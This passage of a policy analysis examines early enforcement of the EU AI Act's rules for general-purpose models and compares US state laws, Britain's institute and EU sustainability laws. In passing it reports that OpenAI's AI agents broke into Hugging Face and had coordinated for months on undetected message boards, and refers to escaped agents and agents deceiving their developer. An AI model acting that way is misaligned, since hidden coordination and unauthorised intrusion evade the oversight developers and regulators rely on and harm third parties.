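The best available way to compare the unit with the American and British institutes is by budget. According to the Associated Press figures, CAISI has about $10 million a year and its British counterpart about eight times as much. If each of the 36 officials cost the Commission €200,000 a year, the unit's staff would cost about €7 million, somewhat less than CAISI's whole budget and about a tenth of the British one. The comparison is crude because the institutes' budgets presumably also cover computing. But neither institute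 can compel a company to do anything, so the EU regulator has by far the strongest legal powers of the three, while its resources seem closer to the American institute's than to the British one's.

The AI Office can bring in outside experts. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation that sets out how developers must give access to a model, how the European Commission chooses independent experts, and how it conducts cases that may end in fines. The regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers themselves. The Commission has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including the testing of AI agents. But Christoph warns that very few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

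Officials also need somewhere safe to run the tests, because a thief could do as much damage with a model stolen from a regulator as with one stolen from its developer. etailment, citing the German site Heise, reports that the Commission is working on its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Commission would not discuss details or say which model versions were involved.

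### The first requests for information

The Commission began by writing to companies. Published accounts differ on when it wrote, whether the companies had to reply, and which questions each received.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August. He is a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, and he quotes the requests' title, "Simple request for information", so he has probably seen one. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which is almost certainly wrong, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August, and the 29th was a Saturday.

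The title makes the requests sound optional. Mondaq explains that a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system such as a chatbot, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. For models, Article 91 lets the Commission require the information, and Mondaq calls the August requests legally binding. The German news agency dpa also called them binding after interviewing Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, in a report carried as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests may have been both "simple" and binding, since "simple" probably means that officials wrote without first adopting a formal decision. On Mondaq's reading, a company that ignored the request would still have risked a fine of up to 3% of its turnover.

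Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first set, about safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal compliance talks with the AI Office. Some news reports merged the two. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), for instance, says more than 30 companies were asked about safety and security.

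Mondaq seems to have got the date wrong, but Anthropic's case supports its account. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic was in regular contact with the AI Office in the spring, so Anthropic hardly belongs in a group of companies that had avoided such talks. Yet Virkkunen has said that both Anthropic and OpenAI received requests. The safety questions therefore probably went to a separate group, whose size the Commission has not disclosed. If so, most of the companies in the EU's first enforcement action on general-purpose AI had to answer questions about copyright and training data, which matter much less to frontier-risk experts.

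The safety questions closely follow the chapter that those experts wrote. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked developers for evidence of how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The question about theft by AI systems suggests that the Commission was still listening to frontier-risk experts.

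In November Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the Act also allows internal testing, and only the voluntary Code makes external testing the normal case. She may just have been simplifying. If the AI Office enforced her reading, though, the experts would get the requirement that legislators refused them in 2023, unless a company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, challenged it in court.

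The AI Office had announced roughly this approach. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises the office's published answers to common questions. The office said that it had relied mainly on technical talks with companies, expected more talks after August, and would use its formal powers when talks were not enough. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office wrote to the two companies because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny is not a strong source, but its account fits the office's stated approach.

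### Replies and further questions

DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that Virkkunen said on 9 November that all the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers. This was 11 weeks after the requests went out. On 6 November the AI Office had also sent more specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had since changed their practices.

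*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the AI Office as investigating the two companies. Virkkunen was more modest, telling the journalists in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that a formal investigation was possible later. By early December the Commission does not appear to have opened a formal investigation, used its power to demand access to a model, or fined anyone under the GPAI rules.

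Constantin also reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The doubt probably comes from the Act's general exemption for testing before release. According to Arab48, Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. OpenAI's case also allows a narrower argument for coverage. Stan reports that one of the two models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, the exemption would be hard to apply to that model.

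The legal question has mattered little so far, because the companies have answered. It would matter much more if the Commission tried to fine one of them. A company facing a penalty of 3% of its turnover would have a strong reason to argue that the Act didn't apply.

### What the Scientific Panel has done

The Scientific Panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Panel includes three of the people who wrote the Code's safety chapter (Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung) and Miles Brundage, who had commented on the Code's drafts.

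The AI Office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. His job is to support the testing and evaluation of models, Mätzler writes. Abate is also on the European Commission's list of Panel members. His dual role should help the Panel's ideas reach officials. But the Panel may have to warn that the AI Office is neglecting a risk, which would be easier if no Panel member also advised the office.

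Little of the Panel's work is public. At its special meeting on loss of control on 9 October, it also discussed how well people can monitor what models do. Four weeks later, the AI Office sent its questions about escaped agents. The meeting may have prompted those questions, but so could months of press coverage. Virkkunen cited the Panel's recommendations in October when she defended the Act's ability to keep up with AI, but she did not make clear which recommendations the AI Office had followed.

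The chair and vice-chair also took part in a meeting of the Advisory Forum, which the AI Office had finally set up. Uuk reports that at this meeting, on 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Forum on enforcement, incidents and the automation of AI research. One of the Forum's two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, works for the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and represents non-commercial views.

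The Panel does not appear to have issued a formal alert. The Commission's page on the Panel, updated on 5 November, describes the special meeting but mentions no alert. However, members have signed declarations of confidentiality, so outsiders might not hear of one. Even without issuing alerts, the Panel might still have influence, because members who can speak to officials directly may see no need for a formal warning. But outsiders cannot tell when officials ignore informal advice.

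It is also unclear whether the Commission has formally designated any model as posing systemic risk. Mätzler reports that providers of such models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, so the AI Office treats some models as posing that risk. But this doesn't prove that any were designated, because models above the computation threshold fall into the class by default.

The AI Office has met at least one request from the experts who wrote the safety chapter. Around the start of enforcement, it launched the reporting channel for whistleblowers that they had asked for, along with a tool for public complaints.

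### Five months to reach Mythos

Access to Anthropic's Mythos models is a good test of the EU's influence because officials badly wanted it and the company had reasons to be careful.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | The British institute published tests of Mythos Preview within six days. Anthropic briefed the Commission on the model's hacking abilities. |
| May | The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. Late in the month, Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. |
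| Summer | The two sides negotiated over the type and scope of access. The White House restricted foreign access to Mythos and later eased the restrictions. |
| 2 August | The AI Office gained the power to demand access to models. |
| 10 September | The Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing a later model, Mythos 5. |

As far as is publicly known, the AI Office never obtained Mythos Preview. ENISA, a different EU body, got the model's successor five months after the British institute had tested the original. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA would not receive the latest version, Mythos 5.1.

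The Act may have helped ENISA get access to Mythos, but there is little sign that it did. In April and May the AI Office had no power to demand access. The legal basis that Jimmy Farrell saw for overseeing Mythos applied only if Anthropic planned to offer the model in the EU. ENISA got access five weeks after the AI Office's powers began, so the possibility of a formal demand may have made Anthropic more willing to grant it, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement". The Act could not have removed the American restrictions, which caused at least some of the delay.

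Experts can sometimes examine frontier models without binding law. Britain had no such law, yet its institute was among the first outside the United States to test Mythos. But voluntary access can end without warning. Business Standard reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the British institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 either. The EU can now at least use the law if a company refuses access to a model it sells in Europe.

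OpenAI was more forthcoming and in May offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model on its own initiative, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that by September ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. EU officials can therefore examine some of the most capable models, but mainly for cybersecurity. There is no public sign that they have tested these models for loss of control or help with biological weapons.

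### Who told the Commission about the break-in?

Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Commission officials had given reporters a different account on 31 July, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, according to the Reuters report in ARY News' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In November Virkkunen partly supported both versions, confirming that the companies had reported incidents but saying that the Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press.

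These accounts are compatible. Incident reports go to the AI Office, not to Parliament, so Benifei may not have known that OpenAI had already contacted the Commission. Virkkunen also mentioned incidents at other companies, so the cases she read about in the press could have been different ones. The officials are the better source on whether OpenAI gave notice, because they would have received it. But they had a motive to appear well informed two days before their powers began.

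If OpenAI gave notice before its announcement, it probably met the Code's five-day deadline, since it went public within days of identifying its own agents as the likely attackers. But the five days began only when it identified them. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's agents had been coordinating on undetected message boards for months before the attack. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes seem unaware of what their agents are doing. A developer that monitors its models badly could therefore report an incident late, or never, without missing the deadline.

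This explains why the AI Office's questions about monitoring are more useful than they may seem. However, they concern use after release, while the summer's incidents happened during tests. In its follow-up questions in November, the AI Office had to ask even for the number of incidents, which suggests that the reports it had received gave it only fragmentary information.

### Have developers changed what they do?

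There is very little evidence that EU rules have changed developers' testing, security or release plans. Most of the known evidence is about paperwork. Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects developers to have checked which rules cover their models, prepared the necessary documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply.

If Mondaq is right about the second set of requests, more than 30 companies had not published a summary of their training data a year after the duty began. Some may have had only older models, for which the deadline is August 2027. Others seem to have done nothing until the AI Office wrote to them, which suggests that the power to fine may matter even for simple paperwork.

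OpenAI's offer of GPT-5.5 Cyber improved officials' position, but it came before the AI Office could demand anything. The company may have been preparing for August, or it may have wanted to compare well with Anthropic, whose talks with the Commission were going slowly. Neither this offer nor Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos is evidence that a developer was responding to the EU's rules.

Virkkunen told dpa that a company that says its system is very dangerous should not put it on the market. She also suggested that some of the industry's warnings about human extinction could be marketing, and that the current risks were mainly in cybersecurity. The Commission hasn't publicly ordered any developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The indicator for this measure is releases that developers delayed or altered because of a rule, and the EU still has no publicly known case.

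The answers to the November questions could provide better evidence, because the AI Office asked how the two companies had corrected their practices. It would still be hard to credit the Act with any improvement, since a company whose agents had accidentally hacked a third party would have good reasons to tighten its security even without a regulator.

### Normal restraint or policy drift?

The best precedent for the AI Office's slow start is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year. He thinks the requests and preliminary findings still made platforms take the law more seriously.

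By this standard, four months without a fine is normal. The AI Office also sent information requests about three weeks after 2 August, passing the first of the tests that Christoph proposed in May. He argued that sending requests soon after that date would show that the office wasn't just waiting for failures.

Christoph's other tests are still unresolved. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code can expect more requests than signatories. It has not said publicly whether Meta, which is outside the Code, has received more, and the known follow-up questions went to two signatories. Christoph also wanted the AI Office to use its talks with developers to obtain binding commitments, which the Act allows, but the Office has announced none.

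Christoph notes that the DSA team had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience from competition cases. But the AI Office had a year of talks with developers before its powers began, so it should have known where the problems were. If it moves as fast as the DSA team did, it should open its first formal proceedings soon.

The Commission has shown that it can act quickly on AI under an older law, the DSA. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Commission opened a formal DSA investigation of X in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images spread on the platform. The images involved Grok, an AI tool on X. On 2 December, the Commission used the DSA again to question Apple, Google and Meta about apps that undress people in photographs, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid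 gender violence pushback*. The AI Omnibus's ban on such systems took effect the same day.

Using the DSA made sense because those cases have obvious victims and the platforms involved were already subject to it. But a habit of using the DSA for urgent cases could leave the AI Act's powers over models largely unused without anyone having decided to abandon them, which would be a typical form of drift.

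The Commission's public statements have become firmer. A spokesman said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control, etailment reports. On 22 October the Commission detected a cyber campaign against its own systems, which it later confirmed was generated by AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *EU Commission confirms AI-generated cyber campaign, no staff-wide breach found*. The attack gives officials a practical reason to care about dangerous models, although it might lead them to assign scarce staff to defending their own networks.

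For now, the AI Office's behaviour looks more like restraint than drift. It wrote to developers within weeks, then asked the two companies at the centre of the incidents for more information. Its staff numbers are more worrying, since an understaffed regulator looks much like a patient one in its first few months. How it handles the replies to the November questions should help to show which it is. If the answers are inadequate, a patient regulator should follow up in 2027 with an evaluation of its own, a binding commitment or formal proceedings, while an understaffed one is more likely to send another round of questions.

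## Cases that separate legal form from politics

Biden's order and the AI Act had different legal forms, but the United States and the EU also differed in other ways. The United States changed its governing party in January 2025. It is home to most of the companies that build frontier models, and its politicians often describe AI as a race with China. Any of these differences could explain why the order was revoked and the Act was not, so the two cases alone cannot show how much legal form mattered.

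Three other cases combine legal form and politics differently. American states passed binding AI laws under the same federal administration that had revoked Biden's order. Britain had a well-funded testing institute but no law on frontier AI, and its governing party changed, as it did in the United States. Amending the EU's corporate sustainability laws required action by the same three institutions as amending the AI Act.

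| Case | If legal form matters most | If politics matters most |
|---|---|---|
| US state laws | They stay in force despite federal hostility | They weaken wherever powerful politicians or companies oppose them |
| The British institute | It shrinks or closes after a change of government | It keeps its money and access as long as ministers want it |
| EU sustainability laws | They survive largely intact | Legislators cut them once the majority changes |

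### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

California's SB 1047 was an early attempt to write frontier-risk experts' concerns into American law. According to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024), it aimed to stop the largest models from causing "critical harms", such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and would have made developers liable in some form. The Hill reports that it would also have required safety testing before release. OpenAI opposed the bill. Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which backed it, noted in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that 32 of the 50 leading AI companies on a Forbes list were in California, so a state law could have reached much of the industry.

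Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This is a fair criticism of any computation threshold, but it can't have been his whole objection, because exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models.

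After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group of AI experts, and SB 53 follows its recommendations, according to the Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025). An official analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors of SB 53. The first two had also backed SB 1047, so the more modest bill came partly from the same groups.

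The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control. These dangers are close to those listed in Biden's order.

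Large developers must:

- publish a framework for managing these risks, and follow it
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, including how far they involved outside evaluators
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

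The law also bars retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger. Since it took effect on 1 January 2026, the largest American developers have therefore had binding safety duties again, though not federal ones.

The duties on this list are weaker than they may appear. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue promises in its framework to have outsiders test every model for biological risks, then skips the tests to release a model sooner. California's attorney general can sue, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of the company's revenue. The AI Act's maximum for a company of that size is 3% of revenue. The developer could also remove the promise before skipping the tests, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

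SB 53's definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control or theft of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have qualified only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. However, SB 53 explicitly covers models that a company uses internally, while lawyers dispute what the AI Act requires for such models.

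An earlier version of California's bill required annual audits by independent third parties, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. The final law requires developers only to describe their approach to outside assessment, so independent testing before release isn't compulsory. KQED summed up the result in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Some of the industry's largest companies still spent millions on a last effort to stop this version, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*.

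### New York's law and California's voluntary audits

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought much of the text into line with SB 53. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, much faster than in California, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The duties begin on 1 January 2027.

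California returned to outside assessment with SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The original bill gave companies a strong incentive to take part. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* describes how developers would have received some protection from liability if they made a genuine, documented effort to meet standards set by independent evaluators. By January 2026 the bill instead created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2026). The version described in a later California State Assembly analysis kept the commission and included audits against an "advanced safety standard".

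Amendments removed both on 24 August, two weeks before the signing. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the amendments in a letter the next day but continued to oppose the bill. The amendments came six weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, so public alarm about frontier models did not prevent legislators from weakening the bill.

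The final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for approving independent auditors. The working groups that help the agency must include both AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Companies don't have to hire an approved auditor, but if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that the system passed an audit under one of the standards identified through this process. The Business Software Alliance feared that this would make companies feel obliged to get audits, and supporters presumably hope it will. CIO Dive reports that a companion bill, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors.

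*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 813 as the first law of its kind in the country. The law gives frontier-risk experts a formal chance to influence what an audit should involve. However, California currently has rules only for choosing auditors and does not require anyone to use them.

### The federal attempt to override the states

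Congress came close to blocking most state AI laws before SB 53 existed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trump then tried to act without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department set up the task force in January. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the department planned to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate trade between states,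 conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise unlawful.

A president can revoke a predecessor's order but not a state's law. Congress can override state laws, as it did for airline prices and routes. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force has no such statute to rely on, so creating it did not by itself change any company's obligations. The task force has to persuade courts to block state laws one at a time. By June 2026 states were passing more AI rules despite Trump's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

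The Justice Department's known cases have not concerned frontier risk. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act, which required companies to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and the department joined two weeks later. It argued that the law itself compelled discrimination by race and sex, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). The department also backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on software that undresses people in photographs, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). In September a judge refused to suspend that ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

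The department does not appear to have challenged SB 53. Its argument about race and sex would not work against a law on catastrophic risk. xAI's other main argument in Colorado, that compulsory disclosures violate free speech, would be easier to adapt because SB 53 consists mostly of such disclosures.

Colorado is the clearest case of a state statute that did not last. The state's own politicians replaced it, which the federal government could not do. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker law on 14 May, before any court had ruled on the original. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it in 2024, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

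### Congress might replace the state laws

The greater danger to SB 53 is a federal statute. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, it would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said this was too little protection.

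The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. In November, after the Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive.

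*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build better ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The roundup's later election count lowers the number of Republicans needed to override a Trump veto to about 31 in the House and 11 in the Senate.

State politicians of both parties want to keep their powers, but they defend some more firmly than others. In September, twenty-six attorneys general asked Congress to require safety testing and leave state laws alone (Crowell & Moring, *State AG News*, 2026). In November, however, the National Governors Association suggested that the federal government should oversee national and international risks, while states govern how people use AI in areas they already regulate (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority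 in National AI Framework*). At a debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed a three-year block on state laws, but he too thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Laws like SB 53 might therefore be among those that states would give up most readily in a bargain.

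The state cases support the legal-form explanation in one important respect. The administration that ended Biden's reporting duties in a day had not removed SB 53 after nearly two years in office. But the test is imperfect because California's legislators and governor, who could repeal SB 53, had recently enacted it. SB 53 was also fairly mild, and a law that places little burden on companies attracts fewer determined opponents. A statute with real penalties might have met more resistance, as SB 1047 did before it could become law.

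### Britain's institute without a law

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023 without legislation. Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it has not passed any. The institute still survived the change of government, which suggests that an institution without a legal basis need not depend on the party that created it.

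Labour kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Rachovitsa argues in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that this was a sharp turn away from safety and towards Trump's priorities. She cites changes to the institute's public materials, in which "societal impacts" became "societal resilience" and references to unequal outcomes and harm to individual welfare disappeared. In her view, the institute now deals only with security, which she defines as protection against outside threats and malicious people. That definition would exclude an AI system that escapes control by itself.

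She is persuasive about the politics of the renaming, but less so about frontier risk. Most of the deleted wording concerned AI's effects on society, which other critics care about more than frontier-risk experts do. Loss of control stayed on the institute's agenda. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control.

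The institute also kept its resources. Rachovitsa calls it the only well-resourced body of its kind, with the largest team in the world working on the science of AI safety. Its budget is about $80 million a year, judging by Associated Press figures, and it had early access to Mythos Preview.

Neither the American centre nor the British institute has a statutory basis, and both got new names in 2025 that left out the word "safety". Yet the British institute is far better funded and still publishes its research. Rachovitsa adds that Britain helped lead the second and third joint testing exercises of the international network of institutes, and that the United States did not take part. Legal form can't explain these differences because it was the same in both countries. The commitment of British ministers explains them much better.

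The British case therefore supports the view that politics matters more than legal form, at least for testing and expertise. It does not show that an institute can replace binding rules, because companies still decide which models to share. The change of government was also a weak test, since Labour had broadly agreed with the Conservatives about the institute and had no political reason to close it.

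### EU sustainability laws lose much of their reach

Two EU laws on corporate sustainability are a harder test for legal entrenchment. The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 required large companies to publish information about their effects on people and the environment. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 required the largest companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains and act on what they found.

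On 26 February 2025, the Commission proposed cutting both, seven months after the due diligence law entered into force. Parliament and the Council postponed many of the duties seven weeks later and finished the cuts in February 2026.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that must report | Generally those with more than 250 employees | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover |
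| Companies that must check supply chains | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
| Plans for moving to a low-carbon economy | Required under the due diligence law | Duty removed |
| Victims' right to sue | EU-wide rules on liability | Left to national law |
| Start of the supply chain duties | July 2027 | July 2029 |

These cuts went deeper than the AI Omnibus, which mostly changed dates. Some companies that had already started reporting under the 2022 law also dropped out of its scope. This weakens the argument that the rules for GPAI models are safe because companies already follow them.

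The politics had changed more than the evidence. The June 2024 European elections moved Parliament to the right, and the new Commission made competitiveness a priority. In November 2025 the European People's Party, the largest group, failed to agree with its usual partners and passed Parliament's position with the votes of parties further to the right. American pressure may also have contributed. In an August 2025 trade statement, the EU had promised to try to keep both laws from unduly restricting transatlantic trade.

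The case of the sustainability laws strongly supports the political explanation. The procedure was supposed to make these laws hard to undo, but a new majority undid them in a year. However, the laws imposed costs on thousands of companies across every member state, so many more companies had a reason to lobby against them than against the systemic-risk regime.

The AI Liability Directive shows how much less protection a proposal has than an enacted law. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.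 The withdrawal did not require a vote in Parliament or the Council, and Axel Voss, who was leading Parliament's work on the directive, objected but could not stop it.

The Commission probably began preparing its work programme before the speech, and governments had made little progress on the directive in more than two years, so the timing of the withdrawal alone doesn't show that the Commission was giving in to American pressure, as some suspect. The withdrawal is also weak evidence about the survival of the AI Act, because the directive, which dealt with lawsuits, had few defenders, and a separate 2024 EU law had already extended product liability to software.

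### How quickly each policy fell

The clearest effect of legal form is on speed.

| Policy | Who had to agree to undo or cut it | Time from the first formal step |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duties | The president | The same day |
| AI Liability Directive | The Commission | About eight months |
| EU sustainability laws | Commission, Parliament and Council | Seven weeks to delay, a year to cut |
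| High-risk duties in the AI Act | Commission, Parliament and Council | About eight months to delay |
| Colorado's AI Act | State legislature and governor | Two years from signing to replacement |

Colorado's figure is not strictly comparable, because it runs from the day the law was signed. Even so, all the binding laws lasted long enough for their supporters to organise, and sometimes to win concessions, such as the smaller version of the sustainability laws that legislators kept. Biden's supporters had no such chance in January 2025. But frontier-risk experts presumably want their rules to last for decades, and a year is short by comparison.

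Industry pressure explains what these laws contain better than whether they survived. California has more leading AI companies than anywhere else, yet it passed SB 53 over the opposition of some of them. The companies had more success with particular provisions, and the bills Newsom signed left out liability and compulsory audits, which would have cost them most. An industry's economic importance to a state can therefore weaken frontier rules without preventing them.

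The effect of competition with China is harder to isolate because it influenced all these governments to some degree. But it does not rule out binding safety duties, since California adopted SB 53 eight months after DeepSeek's R1 alarmed American investors and politicians. Kalish's account of great-power rivalry is therefore more convincing as an explanation of Washington's choices than as a general rule.

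The most informative comparison is within the EU. Using the same procedure, the same Parliament, Commission and national governments made deep cuts to sustainability duties, postponed the high-risk AI duties and left the systemic-risk duties alone. Neither legal form nor the general shift to the right can explain these differences. The outcomes probably differed because the costs of the first two sets of rules fell largely on European companies. If so, the systemic-risk regime survived partly because it had few powerful opponents in Europe, and the law helped mainly by preventing any politician from abolishing the regime alone.
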